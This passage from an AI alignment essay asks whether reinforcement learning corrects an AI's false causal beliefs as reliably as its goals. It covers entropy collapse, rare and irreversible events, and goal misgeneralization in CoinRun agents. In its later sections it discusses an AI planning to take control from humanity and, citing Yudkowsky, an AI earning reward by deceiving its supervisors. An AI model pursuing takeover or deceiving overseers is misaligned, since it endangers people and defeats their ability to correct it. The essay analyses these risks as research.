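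*EEPO* (2025) reports that entropy fell sharply within the first few training steps, even though training included a bonus for variety. The model's accuracy kept rising on its main test but fell on a separate mathematics competition. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that a model that settles on one solution too early may never find a better one.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. If every choice were between two options, the probability of the less likely one would have fallen from about 4.7 to 1.3 percent. The drop is larger for an experiment that takes several unlikely choices in a row, because their probabilities multiply. Three such choices in a row would have gone from about once in 10,000 tries to about once in 440,000. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes the same multiplication in agents that carry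 out long research tasks.

A model should become more consistent once it has found the right answer, so falling entropy is not always a problem. *Long-MDR* therefore treats the fall as premature only if it continues after the reward has stopped improving. The remedy is to return to a copy of the model from before the collapse and resume training more slowly, with a larger bonus for variety. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes a method that keeps entropy close to a chosen course throughout training, which let models keep improving with more data.

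So developers can largely restore lost exploration, and they have a commercial reason to do so because the loss limits performance. But if they intervene only when the reward stalls, they will miss false beliefs that don't reduce reward in training. More varied actions also can't correct an error that only a change in the situation would expose, like that of the CoinRun agents.

### Beliefs that would escape

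False beliefs about rare events are the clearest candidates for going uncorrected. If an event happens once in 10 million episodes, an agent needs about 30 million episodes to have a 95 percent chance of encountering it, and under the 2025 theorem even a very capable agent can get the event's probability badly wrong.

Delay has a similar effect. Whatever happens after a training episode ends earns no reward. An agent that gives financial advice might learn within minutes whether the customer is pleased, but not whether the customer can afford to retire in 30 years. Training would give an agent with long-term goals no more evidence about effects over such periods than it would give one that cares only about the next moment.

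Some tests of an agent's causal beliefs would do too much damage for anyone to run. No company would let an agent delete customer records to teach it why it shouldn't. An agent that expects a bad outcome also has little reason to run the test itself, just as a Babylonian accuser who expected to be punished for lying had little reason to lie.

Irreversible events are harder to learn from, because the learner may not survive to use the lesson. The 2025 theorem rules such events out by assuming that an agent can get from any state of its environment to any other. Later copies of an AI can still learn from a disaster that happened to one copy, if somebody records it and trains them on the record. In a simulator, an agent can crash aircraft thousands of times and still use what it learns. But a simulator contains its builders' beliefs about causes, so an agent trained in it will also learn their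 mistakes.

A plan to take control from humanity would have all of these features. Yudkowsky argues that an AI might not seriously consider such a plan until it expected to succeed, and that people could not learn from a first failure that killed them all. By the same reasoning, nothing would have directly tested the AI's belief that the plan would work. The belief might still be right, since the plan would draw on skills the AI had practiced often, such as programming and persuasion, but it could also be badly wrong, as KataGo was about its rings of stones. An overconfident AI might therefore act too early and fail, which would give people a warning but could do enormous harm.

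### Ways of thinking and particular beliefs

The best argument that training will correct an AI's false causal beliefs is that it can correct the habit that produces them. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 equally common kinds of task, each with its own misleading correlation that breaks in one of every 100 episodes of that task. Any particular correlation then breaks in one of every 100,000 episodes overall, so an exception to it will probably occur within about 300,000 episodes. But some correlation breaks in one of every 100 episodes. If a single habit, such as treating every correlation as a cause, produces all 1,000 errors, an exception will probably occur within 300 episodes, and training can penalize the habit 1,000 times as often as any one of the beliefs it produces.

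This is close to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who both stress that training repairs faulty ways of learning as well as false conclusions. It also fits Lampinen's experiments, in which a network learned a general method of experimenting and applied it to causes it had never encountered. An AI with such a method could correct some of its false beliefs after training, and would have reason to if its plans depended on them.

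Even a perfect reasoner needs evidence, and one with only the weather diary would be undecided about the barometer. That is better than being confidently wrong, because a reasoner who knows that a question is open can test the answer before relying on it. But Fudenberg and Levine's accusers reasoned well and still kept the belief they grew up with, and an AI could start out just as sure of something it learned from text.

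The theorems don't settle whether an AI would develop sound methods before dangerous goals, because they describe what a capable agent must know and not the order in which it learns. The ability to do science and the coherent pursuit of goals might share a deep structure without appearing at the same time. A commenter on Soares's post compares them to matter and energy, which are fundamentally the same thing, although producing a small amount of matter takes an enormous amount of energy.

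The world doesn't correct a goal by itself, and the argument about values is right about that. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level has made no false prediction and has succeeded by its own standard. But designers corrected the CoinRun agents by moving the coin and still rewarding them only for reaching it. Correcting a goal this way requires everything that correcting a belief requires, plus someone who knows what to reward. Yudkowsky doubts that people could do this reliably for a very capable AI, because it could earn the reward by deceiving them.

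The difference between beliefs and goals therefore matters more when people supervise the AI less closely. Steven Byrnes suggests something similar in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, which reviews the case that capabilities generalize farther than alignment and the opposite case. He reconciles the two partly by their different assumptions about supervision and autonomy, though he ends up mostly pessimistic. Under close supervision, people can keep testing and correcting both an AI's beliefs and its goals. An AI that works and learns on its own will still find out when its plans fail, but it won't learn from those failures that its goal is wrong.

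If training does teach good general methods, Yudkowsky's claim holds for an AI's ability to learn and for its beliefs about anything it encounters often. It doesn't hold for every belief, so an AI could surpass people in most fields and still be wrong about events that its training never included. Such errors would make its behavior less predictable but wouldn't bring its goals closer to human ones, so they don't answer the half of the argument about values.
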